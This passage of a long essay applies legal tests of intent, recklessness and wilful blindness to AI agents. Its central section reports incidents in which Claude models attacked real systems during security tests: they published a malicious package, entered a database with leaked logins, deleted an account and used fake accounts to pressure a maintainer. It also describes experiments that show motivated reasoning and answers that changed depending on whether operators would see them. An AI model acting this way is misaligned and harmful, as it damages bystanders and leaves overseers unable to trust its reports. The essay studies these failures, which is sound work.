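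The agent does not have to be perfect. If it achieves every such goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would, the error bound is that of a perfect agent divided by √(1 − δ). A high failure rate δ therefore makes the estimate worse, but a longer sequence of sub-goals can compensate. Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them. The procedure still recovered the environment with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

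The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state of the environment to any other, so it doesn't cover environments that contain irreversible harms, such as death or the loss of the only backup. A competent agent may still have learned to predict those harms. The robot's hall meets the assumption only if somebody replaces the vase after each breakage. The examiner's goal also requires a supply of vases, because it involves ten attempts.

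*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or sometimes choose at random. Its proof needs a much smaller collection of goals than the original, but still requires every state to be reachable. An agent therefore cannot avoid learning about its environment by randomising its choices, although the model an examiner can recover from it is less accurate.

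*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that the agent do well on average. Its proof treats each choice between goals as a bet. Suppose an agent bets on whether a vase will break, and loses 5 per cent of the success it could have had. If the vase has a 0.99 probability of breaking, the agent can bet the wrong way only about 5 per cent of the time. If the probability is 0.55, it can bet the wrong way about 27 per cent of the time, because each wrong bet reduces its success very little. Good performance is therefore much stronger evidence that an agent can predict near-certain results, which are the ones that matter for oblique intent, than that it can predict uncertain ones.

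However, the bets must be about the harm in question. Nayebi notes that no such theorem implies that an agent must distinguish between states that its goals never test. An agent that has succeeded at thousands of goals involving doors and corridors may therefore have learned nothing about vases.

The robot in the hall has only one goal, and a policy for a single goal reveals far less about its environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much an observer learns about an environment from being told the best policy for one reward. If the observer first considers all possible environments equally likely, they learn exactly *n* log *m* bits, where *n* is the number of states and *m* the number of actions. For a hall with eight positions and four actions, that is 8 × 2 = 16 bits, whereas a full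 description of the hall needs 8 × 4 × 7 = 224 separate probabilities. The 16 bits record only which of the four actions is best in each position.

### Plans inside a model-free network

The theorems let us infer an agent's information from its choices, but researchers have also looked for predictions inside a trained network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had no explicit model of the game, but it behaved as if it planned ahead. For example, it solved more puzzles when the researchers made it wait a few steps before moving.

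Bush and colleagues would call this planning only if the agent formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted under their influence. They trained probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. These probes did much better than similar probes given only the board, which suggests that the network had computed this information itself.

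Together the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over several rounds of computation, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples the agent appeared to start on an obvious route, find it blocked and replace it with a longer one. This evaluation step is the weakest part of the case because the evidence for it is qualitative.

The researchers then edited the activations to see whether the plans influenced the agent's moves. They built 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. The agent normally took the shorter option. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. The agent then solved 90 to 99 per cent of the walking puzzles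 by the long path and 56 to 81 per cent of the pushing puzzles by the long route, depending on which of the network's three layers they edited. Random patterns of similar size succeeded on average in about a third of cases or fewer.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined another Sokoban network of the same design and found part of the mechanism. Some groups of activations, which they call path channels, store the future moves of the boxes and the agent. Some of the weights connecting these channels encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a model of the game. When the researchers erased what 59 path channels had stored from the previous step, the share of puzzles the network solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing this to 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still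 reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

"Model-free" therefore describes how engineers trained an agent, and the trained network may still contain a model. But both teams studied small networks playing a game with simple rules. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in one other kind of network and one other game, but left open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

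The plans also consisted of things the agent needed to win. If a Sokoban board had a vase on one square, with no penalty for breaking it, a probe might show that the agent was going to push a box through that square. An examiner who knew about the vase could predict that it would break, but to attribute that prediction to the agent, the examiner would need a probe that detected a representation of the breakage inside the agent.

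### Knowing without thinking

The theorems and the Sokoban experiments provide different kinds of evidence about foresight. Richens and colleagues say they proved that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A footpath may bend round a bog because people who walked straight on got wet. A surveyor could work out where the bog is from the path's shape, but nobody would say the path foresaw anything.

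Their theorem also recovers the true probabilities, while a subjective test concerns what the defendant believed. Richens and colleagues point out that their procedure would recover the agent's beliefs if an examiner assumed that the agent performs well by the standards of its own model. But this assumption presupposes that the agent has such a model, which a sceptic about model-free agents denies.

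People can also have information that they don't use. A guest running for a taxi with a long suitcase might knock over a vase he has walked past all week. He knows every fact he needs to predict this, but he is thinking only about the taxi and doesn't put them together.

The *Woollin* direction does not define "appreciated", but it would be odd to say that this guest appreciated that the vase was virtually certain to break. He may still bear some blame. In *R v Parker* (1977), a man who had slammed down a public telephone in a temper and broken it said he had not thought about damaging it. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for criminal damage because he had closed his mind to the obvious. That was a finding of recklessness, though, and it relied on the assumption that an adult holding a telephone knows it can break, whereas a court has no similar assumption to make about a policy.

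The guest is also closer to foresight than a policy from which an examiner has extracted a model, because a shout of "Mind the vase!" would have been enough to make him use what he knew. To extract the model, the examiner sets the policy a long series of artificial goals and calculates a probability from its answers, and the agent may be unable to do that calculation itself. Activations that identify the harm just before the act are better evidence of foresight, because they show that the information was present at the right time. But the information may still have been unable to influence the decision, just as a person can see a warning sign without taking it in.

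### Whether foresight could have changed the action

One way to exclude such idle information is to count a prediction as foresight only if it could have changed what the agent did. This fits the ordinary reason for blaming people who foresee harm, which is that they could have stopped. It also excludes predictions that come too late, as when a driver who has lost control on ice sees that he is going to hit a cyclist.

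For a prediction to count as foresight, it must have been available to the process that chose the action, so that it would have made a difference if the harm had mattered enough. It need not have actually changed the choice, because the insurance bomber, the standard example of oblique intent, would still have planted his bomb if he had believed that everyone would survive. A rule that required an actual difference would therefore acquit him because of his indifference.

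An examiner can test this by adding a charge, like the one Bob faced for Alice's car, and watching what the agent does *before* any retraining. Psychologists use a similar test to identify habits in animals. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unpleasant to it. If the rat keeps pressing the lever when no food arrives, the action is probably a habit, because the rat's present attitude to the food is not controlling it. The table applies the test to four versions of the robot, with a new charge of 3 points for breaking the vase.

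| Robot | What an examiner can find about the vase | First response to the new charge |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free, no penalty in training | Nothing | Keeps to the short route |
| Model-free, penalty of 1 in training | An unexplained extra cost of 1 on the second step | Keeps to the short route |
| Used a model in training but does not consult it when acting | "Vase broken", in the stored model | Keeps to the short route |
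| Consults a model before each action | "Vase broken", predicted before the step | Takes the clear route, because 7 − 3 = 4 is less than 5 |

Only the last robot has foresight in the required sense. It already had that foresight while it was still breaking vases, before anyone introduced the penalty. The third robot makes a prediction but never uses it. The first two could learn to avoid the vase, but only by breaking it several more times.

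However, an agent doesn't necessarily foresee a harm just because what it has learned about the harm can affect its choice. Suppose the designers had trained a model-free robot with a penalty of 3 from the start, so that it learned to take the clear route. Building work then lengthens that route to eight steps, and after some practice the robot values it at 2. The short route is still worth 4, so the robot switches to it and breaks the vase. The penalty affected the robot's choice while the clear route was short enough, but the robot learned only that the short route scores 3 points less than its length would suggest. Similarly, a dog can learn to stay off the sofa because its owner scolds it, without knowing that mud stains the cushions.

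A finding of oblique intent would therefore need evidence that the agent had information identifying the harm and that this information could have affected its decision. The Sokoban experiments provide both for box movements, because the probes identify particular moves and editing the patterns they detect changes the agent's route. Readings of activations alone, like those from Claude models, cannot provide both.

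The test is also harder to apply to a large network than to the robot. The designers can penalize the robot for breakages by changing one number in its scoring. A network like the Sokoban agent has no such number, so an examiner would have to edit its activations. If its behaviour didn't change, the harm might have had no influence on its choices, or the examiner might have edited the wrong activations.

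## Claude Mythos 5 on the real internet: what the system said and what it could tell

The robot in the hall stored no prediction about the vase it broke, but a language model may write thousands of words about what its actions will do. An examiner then has to decide whether those words reflect what the model could tell about its situation. Anthropic faced this problem in 2026, after discovering that Claude models had broken into strangers' computer systems.

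Anthropic disclosed four such incidents, all from security tests called capture-the-flag exercises. A tester describes a fictional scenario and a target machine, and the model must break into the machine and find a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The testers told each model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions set no limits on where the model could look.

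Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, to get its fictional target to install it. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked its login details, and Mythos 5 used these to enter the company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, could not find its flag and attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloading users' data and deleting an account. An unreleased research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically. It broke into a neighbouring system, then stopped after recognising a real company's name.

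In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the exit command did not work. It also broke into a stranger's machine and read one person's personal information.

### Anthropic's two accounts

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, described the first three incidents as closer to a failure of the test set-up than of the models. It said that Mythos 5 had believed the repository was part of the simulation, and that such beliefs were arguably reasonable. Anthropic also took some comfort from the fact that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

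One passage in the July account did not fit this explanation well. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year.

By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment, in which it included the fourth incident and withdrew its earlier claims about what the models had believed. It said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thought Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing.

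The change matters for every test of intention. Someone who burns down a real building may not intend any harm to its owner if he sincerely believes it is a film set, but he has no such excuse if he only claims to have believed it.

### The same evidence, in and out of context

Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system. The researchers showed each output that the model had received from a computer during the incident to a separate copy of the model, without any context. The copies judged that 79 per cent of these outputs came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified the evidence as real in only three places, about 1 per cent of its actions. For 72 per cent of its actions, it reasoned as if the output were part of a simulation, and for the remaining 27 per cent it did not consider whether the output was real.

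Comparing 79 per cent with 1 per cent exaggerates the bias. The copies were asked a question that the acting model had to raise unprompted, and people rarely remark that their surroundings are real. The acting model had also read an instruction, which the copies had not, saying that there was no internet access, and this gave it a good reason to expect a simulation. But silence does not explain the 72 per cent, and Mythos 5 should have trusted the instruction less with each sign that it was wrong. Instead, it treated some of those signs as proof of how elaborate the simulation was.

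The researchers also paused the record of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding to publish the package, the model acknowledged in about 88 per cent of its answers that they might. This share fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400. These percentages are the share of answers in which the model acknowledged the possibility, not its estimate of how likely harm was.

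Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when the question described the reply as a private note that the operators would not see, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. Anthropic calls this effect modest, but thinks it suggests that the model suppresses its concerns when communicating with people. Calling the note private may also have affected the answers by implying that there was something to confess.

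When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of cases it withdrew the admission and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7 per cent. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When the researchers pointed out that it had said it would not take this step against a real target, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent. Their remark contained no new evidence about the target, so the revision looks more like a defence of the plan than a better estimate.

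### Changing what the model saw

To find out whether the model's apparent belief affected its actions, Anthropic replayed the run with altered evidence. When the researchers added signs of a real system at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit itself to the package, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45 per cent. From an earlier point, it acted outside the test environment in 74 to 89 per cent of replays, whether the researchers added signs of a real system, signs of a fake one or nothing. In one replay the model wrote that it seemed to have found either the real index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

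The effect was much stronger when the researchers inserted a plain statement that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route in these replays, but in 22 per cent of them it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

A reminder of the task's limits worked only briefly. The model stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays when the last thing it had read was a message saying that only the named systems were in scope. When the same message came three turns earlier, the model stopped in 40 per cent. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity gives it a kind of momentum, which may also have affected how it read new evidence.

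The researchers then looked for doubts that the model had not written down. At 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tool that translates activations into short descriptions indicated that the environment was real. Another tool, which compares activations with those that usually precede a particular word, found traces of words such as "probably" at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar text.

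The translation tool also labelled 4 per cent of the model's reassuring answers as rationalisations. Anthropic notes that the tool may simply have described the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. Because this tool can produce made-up details and the other tool scores only single words, Anthropic regards the results as weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully match its internal state.

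### Assumed permission and a lucky stop

Opus 4.7 recognised that it was on the real internet. During the attack it wrote that it had reached a real website with real users, and when the researchers paused the run and asked, it identified the target as a real company in 89 per cent of answers. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and the test network could reach it. In its reasoning, it questioned who owned the site or who had given permission in only 1.5 per cent of replays.

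Experiments support this explanation. In unaltered replays, Opus 4.7 acted against the company 69 per cent of the time. A registration record showing that the business had existed for years lowered this only to 67 per cent. A notice forbidding access lowered it to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining actions involved reading without changing anything. A note from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero. The model's behaviour therefore depended on whether it seemed to have permission.

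Unlike Mythos 5, the research model investigated whether the internet it could reach was real. It spent roughly 50,000 tokens on the question and concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. Separate copies of the model thought that 66 per cent of the evidence from this period indicated a real system, but the model itself had described only 31 per cent of it that way. It later took the machines near its lost target to be targets for other contestants. When it finally recognised a real company, it declared the company out of scope and stopped.

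In July this had looked like the most encouraging episode. But when Anthropic replayed the moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be

1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 0.43.

If the model's decisions were not independent, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know how independent they were. The model seldom concluded by itself that its target was real, but when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, it stopped every time.

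When the researchers offered the research model a way to give up on an impossible task without penalty, it abandoned the task in every replay that began at the point where its target disappeared.

### The same model, asked and acting

Another incident lets us compare more directly what Mythos 5 said with what it did. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave the model a similar exercise and deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst of these, it submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

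In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the moment just before the model submitted the code. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers rewrote the model's summary in neutral language and added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They let some copies of the model continue the task while another program simulated the internet, and they questioned other copies.

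Given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But the copies that continued the task kept attacking or preparing to attack, including all 25 given 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, three of 25 copies still attacked.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep one. Another was that the exercise had to have a solution, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution. The researchers catalogued 15 types of bad argument, and all of them favored the maintainer being simulated. Ordinary carelessness would probably have produced some errors in the other direction, so the researchers describe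 this as motivated reasoning.

Five other models also frequently attacked in conditions where they said that attacking would harm real people. But this result depended on how the question was worded. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between what models said and what they did in just three models, including Mythos 5.

### Whether the answers report beliefs

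These experiments treat a model's answers as evidence of what it believes, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model's beliefs may shift with its context. In the PyPI run, Mythos 5's acknowledgements of possible harm fell to near zero after the first summary replaced its history, then rose to about 40 per cent after the second summary, although the internet had not changed.

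A legal test can handle a belief that changes over time, because it concerns the moment of the act. It has more trouble with answers that, at the same moment, change with the wording of the question. Anthropic found that asking Mythos 5 what was going on often produced a different reply from asking whether it was connected to the real internet. Smolin and Wilder found that capable models answered fairly consistently about patients and experiments, but in those tasks an honest answer would not have forced a model to abandon a plan. It is safer to treat Mythos 5's figure of 5 per cent as one of several answers it might have given than as a measurement of a settled belief.

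Language models also did most of the grading. Anthropic's researchers designed the graders and read the outputs that the graders flagged, but could not check every decision. The researchers trust comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict in one condition will probably be too strict in the other. This reasoning supports the private-note result, in which only the description of the reply changed. It supports the comparison between 79 and 1 per cent less strongly, because the copies judged single outputs while a grader classified the acting model's reasoning.

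Anthropic was also assessing its own product. It had an obvious interest in the mild explanation it gave in July, so publishing a harsher one within six weeks counts in its favour. It also released the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can check its reading of that incident. But Anthropic chose the experiments, and outsiders cannot repeat those on the other three. AISI reached similar conclusions about biased reasoning from a different incident, but that incident occurred in a test AISI had run itself, and AISI worked closely with Anthropic on the analysis.

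METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate the four incidents. Anthropic promised it wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a different document for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on that document, so their review does not confirm or refute Anthropic's account of the incidents.

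### Virtual certainty

If Mythos 5 were a human defendant, the verdict on virtual certainty would depend on the harm. When strangers' machines ran its code, this did nothing to help Mythos 5 find the flag, so it was a side effect. It was also probably a virtual certainty in fact, because security companies routinely install new packages to check them. Mythos 5 could foresee it only if it thought the repository was real:

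P(strangers run the code) = P(repository is real) × P(strangers run the code | repository is real).

Even if the last term is 1, the model's estimate of 5 per cent gives a probability of 0.05, far from virtual certainty. Ashton's second clause, which covers harm that is certain *if the plan succeeds*, does not apply either, because in a simulation the plan could have succeeded without harming anyone.

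A prosecutor would answer that the 5 per cent was not sincere, and that copies of the model recognised most of the evidence as real. But those copies had no plan to protect, and each judged a single output. Their judgements show what Mythos 5 could infer from the evidence, but not what information it was using when it acted.

In the replays with the plain statement, Mythos 5 stopped uploading by the original route. This suggests that it was not already certain, because telling an agent something it already knows should not change what it does. It may instead have known all along and stopped because the statement made its excuse unusable. The private notes and the activation readings fit that explanation but are too weak to establish it.

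Mythos 5 deliberately used the leaked login details to enter the security company's database in pursuit of the flag, so it gained access by direct intention rather than as a side effect. It is unclear whether Mythos 5 knew an existing fact, namely that the database belonged to an outsider.

### Wilful blindness

The rule on wilful blindness covers existing facts, including whether the internet was real. But it requires awareness of a high probability, and an estimate of 5 per cent is too low, so the rule does not apply unless the examiner rejects the estimate as insincere.

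The exception for actual belief is harder to apply. Mythos 5 reached its conclusion by bad reasoning, but people sincerely believe many things for bad reasons. On Kennedy's reading in *Jewell*, the exception would cover a Mythos 5 that had talked itself into believing in the simulation, but not one that only wrote that it did. The contradictory answers count against sincerity. But in 73 per cent of answers the model did not acknowledge possible harm even in its private notes, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

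Under *Global-Tech*, the prosecution would also have to show deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real, although it took about 1,300 actions between its decision and the upload and could have done so then. This failure to check doesn't show that it deliberately avoided checking. An experiment in which stronger suspicions made the model less likely to investigate would be better evidence, but Anthropic reported no such experiment.

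Mythos 5 may have failed to check because it was in the habit of assuming a simulation, not because it was trying to remain ignorant. Many of the websites and applications it used in training were simulations, so it was usually right to treat them as fake. In one training task, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. Anthropic found reckless or dishonest acts with this kind of excuse in about 0.025 per cent of training episodes. These acts became less common as training continued, so Anthropic could not conclude that training had rewarded them.

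### Recklessness

A much smaller perceived risk can be enough for recklessness. Mythos 5 wrote that a real upload would be wrong, noticed a sign that the internet was real, and continued because it was *fairly* confident that the internet was not real. If a man points a gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger, thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that it contains a live round, he is reckless unless he has an extraordinary reason. Mythos 5's reason was to complete an exercise, and failing it would not have hurt anyone.

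The finding depends on when the court thinks the act took place. Mythos 5 acknowledged the risk around the time of its decision, but almost never when questioned at the point of publication. If only that later moment counts, it may have been negligent, since any competent security tester would have known that the repository was real. Judging the whole course of conduct makes more sense. A driver who notices in the morning that his brakes are failing, persuades himself by the afternoon that they are fine, and then sets out has consciously taken a risk.

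Anthropic also uses the word "recklessness", but means a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. A model could have that tendency without noticing a risk. The early version of Opus 4.6 came close to this, since only 1 per cent of its reasoning passages mentioned that the machines might have nothing to do with the exercise. It looks negligent for most of the run, and a case that it was reckless in the legal sense would have to rely on those few passages.

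### Mistake about permission

Under the *Model Penal Code*, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the person lacked the mental state the offence requires. Someone who leaves a restaurant with another customer's umbrella, thinking it is his own, is not a thief. Opus 4.7 had a similar excuse for entering the company's systems, since it apparently thought the organisers had arranged this with the company. The notice forbidding access changed what the model did, which makes the excuse more convincing than a statement alone would be.

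But the defence covers only what the company's supposed permission would have allowed, and permission to test a website would not obviously include permission to delete a customer's account. A careless mistake is also no defence to an offence that requires only negligence, and Opus 4.7 had very little reason to think that the company had agreed.

Its answers under questioning were more damaging. When Anthropic asked what the system was, Opus 4.7 put the chance that it belonged to a real company unrelated to the exercise at 25 per cent on average. An intruder who consciously accepts a one in four chance that he has no permission is probably reckless. When the researchers also asked who had authorised the attack, and whether that authorisation covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it had no permission. That question practically supplied the answer, so the concession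 shows that the model could work this out with help, but not that it had already done so.

### When words and answers lead to different verdicts

The table compares the models' stated foresight (what they wrote while acting) with their elicited foresight (what they said when someone paused or copied the run and asked them).

| Moment | What the model wrote | What it said when asked | Effect on the verdict |
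|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 decides to publish the package | A real upload would be wrong, but this is probably a simulation | Real effects are possible, in most answers | None; reckless on either |
| Mythos 5 publishes the package | The environment is simulated | The same, in nearly all answers | None; negligent on either, if only this moment counts |
| Mythos 5 attacks the maintainer in AISI's replays, after 16 clarifications | Often that the maintainer is simulated, or nothing about harm | Usually that the attack would harm a real person | Negligent or reckless on its words; knowledge on its answers |
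| Opus 4.7 attacks the company | The company is real and part of the exercise | One in four chance that it is unrelated | Mistaken on its words; reckless on its answers |
| The research model breaks into a neighbouring system | The machine is part of the exercise | Almost always the same | None; mistaken on either |

The biggest difference is in AISI's replays. If the answers show what the acting copies appreciated, Mythos 5 attacked knowing that it would harm someone, and an English jury could find that it intended the harm. But different copies gave those answers, and a direct question about harm may have led them to a judgement that no acting copy made. The replays were also simulations, so a copy that treated the maintainer as simulated was right, even if its reasons were bad.

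Relying only on what a model writes also has a serious disadvantage. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 simulated exercises based on the incidents. In 76 per cent of the harmful runs it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the other 24 per cent it accepted that the systems were real but took the people for bots or actors. It never wrote in these runs that both the systems and the people were real. An examiner who accepted these statements would never find that it had knowingly harmed anyone.

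### Double effect

Double effect distinguishes harm that serves the agent's purpose from harm that is a side effect. Mythos 5 would have had the same reason to publish the package even if no outsider could have installed it, so the harm to these bystanders was a side effect. The doctrine still does not excuse that harm, because completing an exercise is not a proportionate reason to run malicious code on strangers' computers. The model could instead have reported that it was unable to find the flag.

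Entering the security company's database fails an additional condition, because the intrusion was a means of continuing the search. The attack on the maintainer in AISI's incident is a clearer case. Mythos 5 used fake accounts to get the maintainer to accept harmful code, so its plan relied on deceiving a person. This is direct agency on Quinn's definition, and it needs a stronger justification than harming a bystander does.

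These verdicts assume that Mythos 5 foresaw harm to someone real. If it sincerely believed that everyone it encountered was simulated, it did not aim to harm a real person or accept such harm as a side effect. An agent can therefore meet Mangan's four conditions by reasoning badly about whether anyone is there, because it then foresees no bad effect to which they apply. The doctrine can avoid this result only if the precautions it demands include finding out whether anyone is there. The strategic bomber could not excuse himself by assuming that the school was empty if he had seen children go in that morning.

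## A trading program and a hacking law: whose knowledge counts in court

Before examiners could pause an automated system and question it, courts were already deciding what the owners of such systems knew. The Singapore Court of Appeal decided one such case, *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, in 2020. Quoine ran an exchange where customers traded cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin and Ether. It also placed most of the standing offers on the exchange, using a program that followed prices elsewhere. The dispute began on April 13, 2017, when Quoine changed several passwords and neglected to update this program, which stopped placing offers. Over the next six days, the offers already on the exchange began to run out.

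B2C2, another trading company, had its own program on the exchange. The program calculated its prices from other people's offers, and its author, Maxime Boonen, had set it to sell Ether at a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin each when there were too few offers. The market price in April 2017 was about 0.04 Bitcoin. On April 19, the shortage of offers caused the exchange's software to classify two customers as unable to repay Ether they had borrowed. The software automatically bought Ether for them at the best price available, which was soon B2C2's. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,093 Bitcoin for Ether worth about 12 Bitcoin.

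Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, because under the exchange's terms a filled order was irreversible. Quoine's main defence was *unilateral mistake*. In Singapore a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. If the other side didn't know but ought to have, a court may still set the contract aside if that side behaved unconscionably. The customers had never expected to pay 250 times the market price. But when the computers made the trades, nobody at B2C2 knew about them.

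### The programmer's state of mind

Four of the five judges decided that Boonen's knowledge mattered, because his program was *deterministic*: it always gave the same output for the same input and could do only what he had programmed it to do. The court could therefore trace the price of 10 Bitcoin back to the person who chose it. The trial judge had compared the program to a kitchen blender. Someone who switches on a blender has an intention while it runs, whereas the relevant intention for trading software is the one formed earlier by the person who made it work as it does.

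Boonen had settled on the fallback price by June 2016, so he could not have known about a mistake that customers would make the following April. Two academics whom the majority quoted thought it unrealistic to expect a programmer to predict the future. The majority replied that he need only have known of the *kind* of mistake. It asked whether he had written the program knowing, or when he ought to have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of this. The majority would also count anything he learned between writing the program and the trades, so a programmer who heard that another company's system had failed, and left his own running to profit from it, could not rely on having been innocent when he wrote the code.

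Boonen had no such knowledge. He had begun with a very high fallback price, then cut it to 50 and later to 10. The trial judge accepted that he wanted mainly to keep the program working and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen knew offers on the exchange might run out, but he thought a trade at the fallback price unlikely and had not considered in any detail how one might happen. The trial judge called the choice opportunistic but not sinister. The contracts therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by reversing them.

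The majority also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contracts. That finding alone might have defeated the main form of the defence, so the ruling on programmers' knowledge is a weaker precedent than it would be if the result had depended on it.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine reverse the trades. His disagreement with the majority can be written as a choice between two probabilities:

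P(mistake | trade at 10 Bitcoin)

P(mistake | trade at 10 Bitcoin, and the state of the market that night)

The majority asked about the first probability. When Boonen wrote the program, he could reasonably have put it well below 1, because some extraordinary event in the market might also produce such a trade. The second probability was close to 1, because B2C2 had connections to 15 exchanges and could see that nothing extraordinary had happened on the others. At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine to report a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

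Lord Mance proposed asking what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Courts normally consider the circumstances of a deal when deciding whether one side knew of a mistake. If a seller quotes a price per pound when he means a price per piece, the buyer can tell from the state of the market that something is wrong. Lord Mance saw no reason to ignore such evidence just because the parties had used computers, which he called "outworkers, not overlords". Nobody had suggested that giving back the windfall would harm B2C2 or anyone else.

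The majority thought this test artificial. The parties had chosen a way of trading that gave nobody a chance to check the price before a trade went through, so a court should not imagine a negotiation that never happened. Boonen's email showed what he knew after the trades, and his alarm suggested that he had not planned to exploit a breakdown.

Lord Mance's test is attractive in a dispute over who should keep some money, but it would be a poor test of criminal intention. It credits B2C2 with a conclusion that nobody there had reached at the time, which is close to treating elicited foresight as actual foresight.

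### A price that nobody chose

The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". The majority confined its rule to deterministic programs, but its definition of "deterministic" combines two properties: being repeatable and applying pre-programmed rules. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* combines them too. A trained policy can be repeatable without applying pre-programmed rules. If its weights are fixed and it makes no random choices, it always gives the same output for the same input, although no programmer chose that output. Conversely, a program that chooses at random between prices of 9 and 10 is unpredictable, but its programmer knows both prices and why they are there. The majority's reasoning still applies to that program but not to the trained policy, so it depends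 on a programmer having chosen the possible outputs rather than on repeatability.

Suppose B2C2 had trained its program by rewarding it for profit in simulated markets, some of which broke down. High offers would have been profitable during the breakdowns, and training might have adjusted the program's weights so that it asked for 10 Bitcoin whenever offers were scarce. Nobody could then explain in court why the price was 10 Bitcoin.

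Part of the majority's rule would still work. If B2C2's staff had tested the policy, seen that it made much of its money from other companies' failures and left it running, they would have known about this kind of mistake before the trades. The court treats wilful blindness as actual knowledge, so staff who suspected the truth could not evade the rule by avoiding the test results. The rule would not cover staff who had never thought about it.

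A court could instead look for the knowledge in the trading policy. An examiner might find activations that distinguish a broken exchange from a busy one, and show that changing them changes the price. But the law would need a further rule to treat this as B2C2's knowledge, and *Quoine* does not supply one. Courts often treat a company as knowing what its human agents know, but a trading policy is not a legal person whose knowledge they can attribute to the company.

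### Break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare

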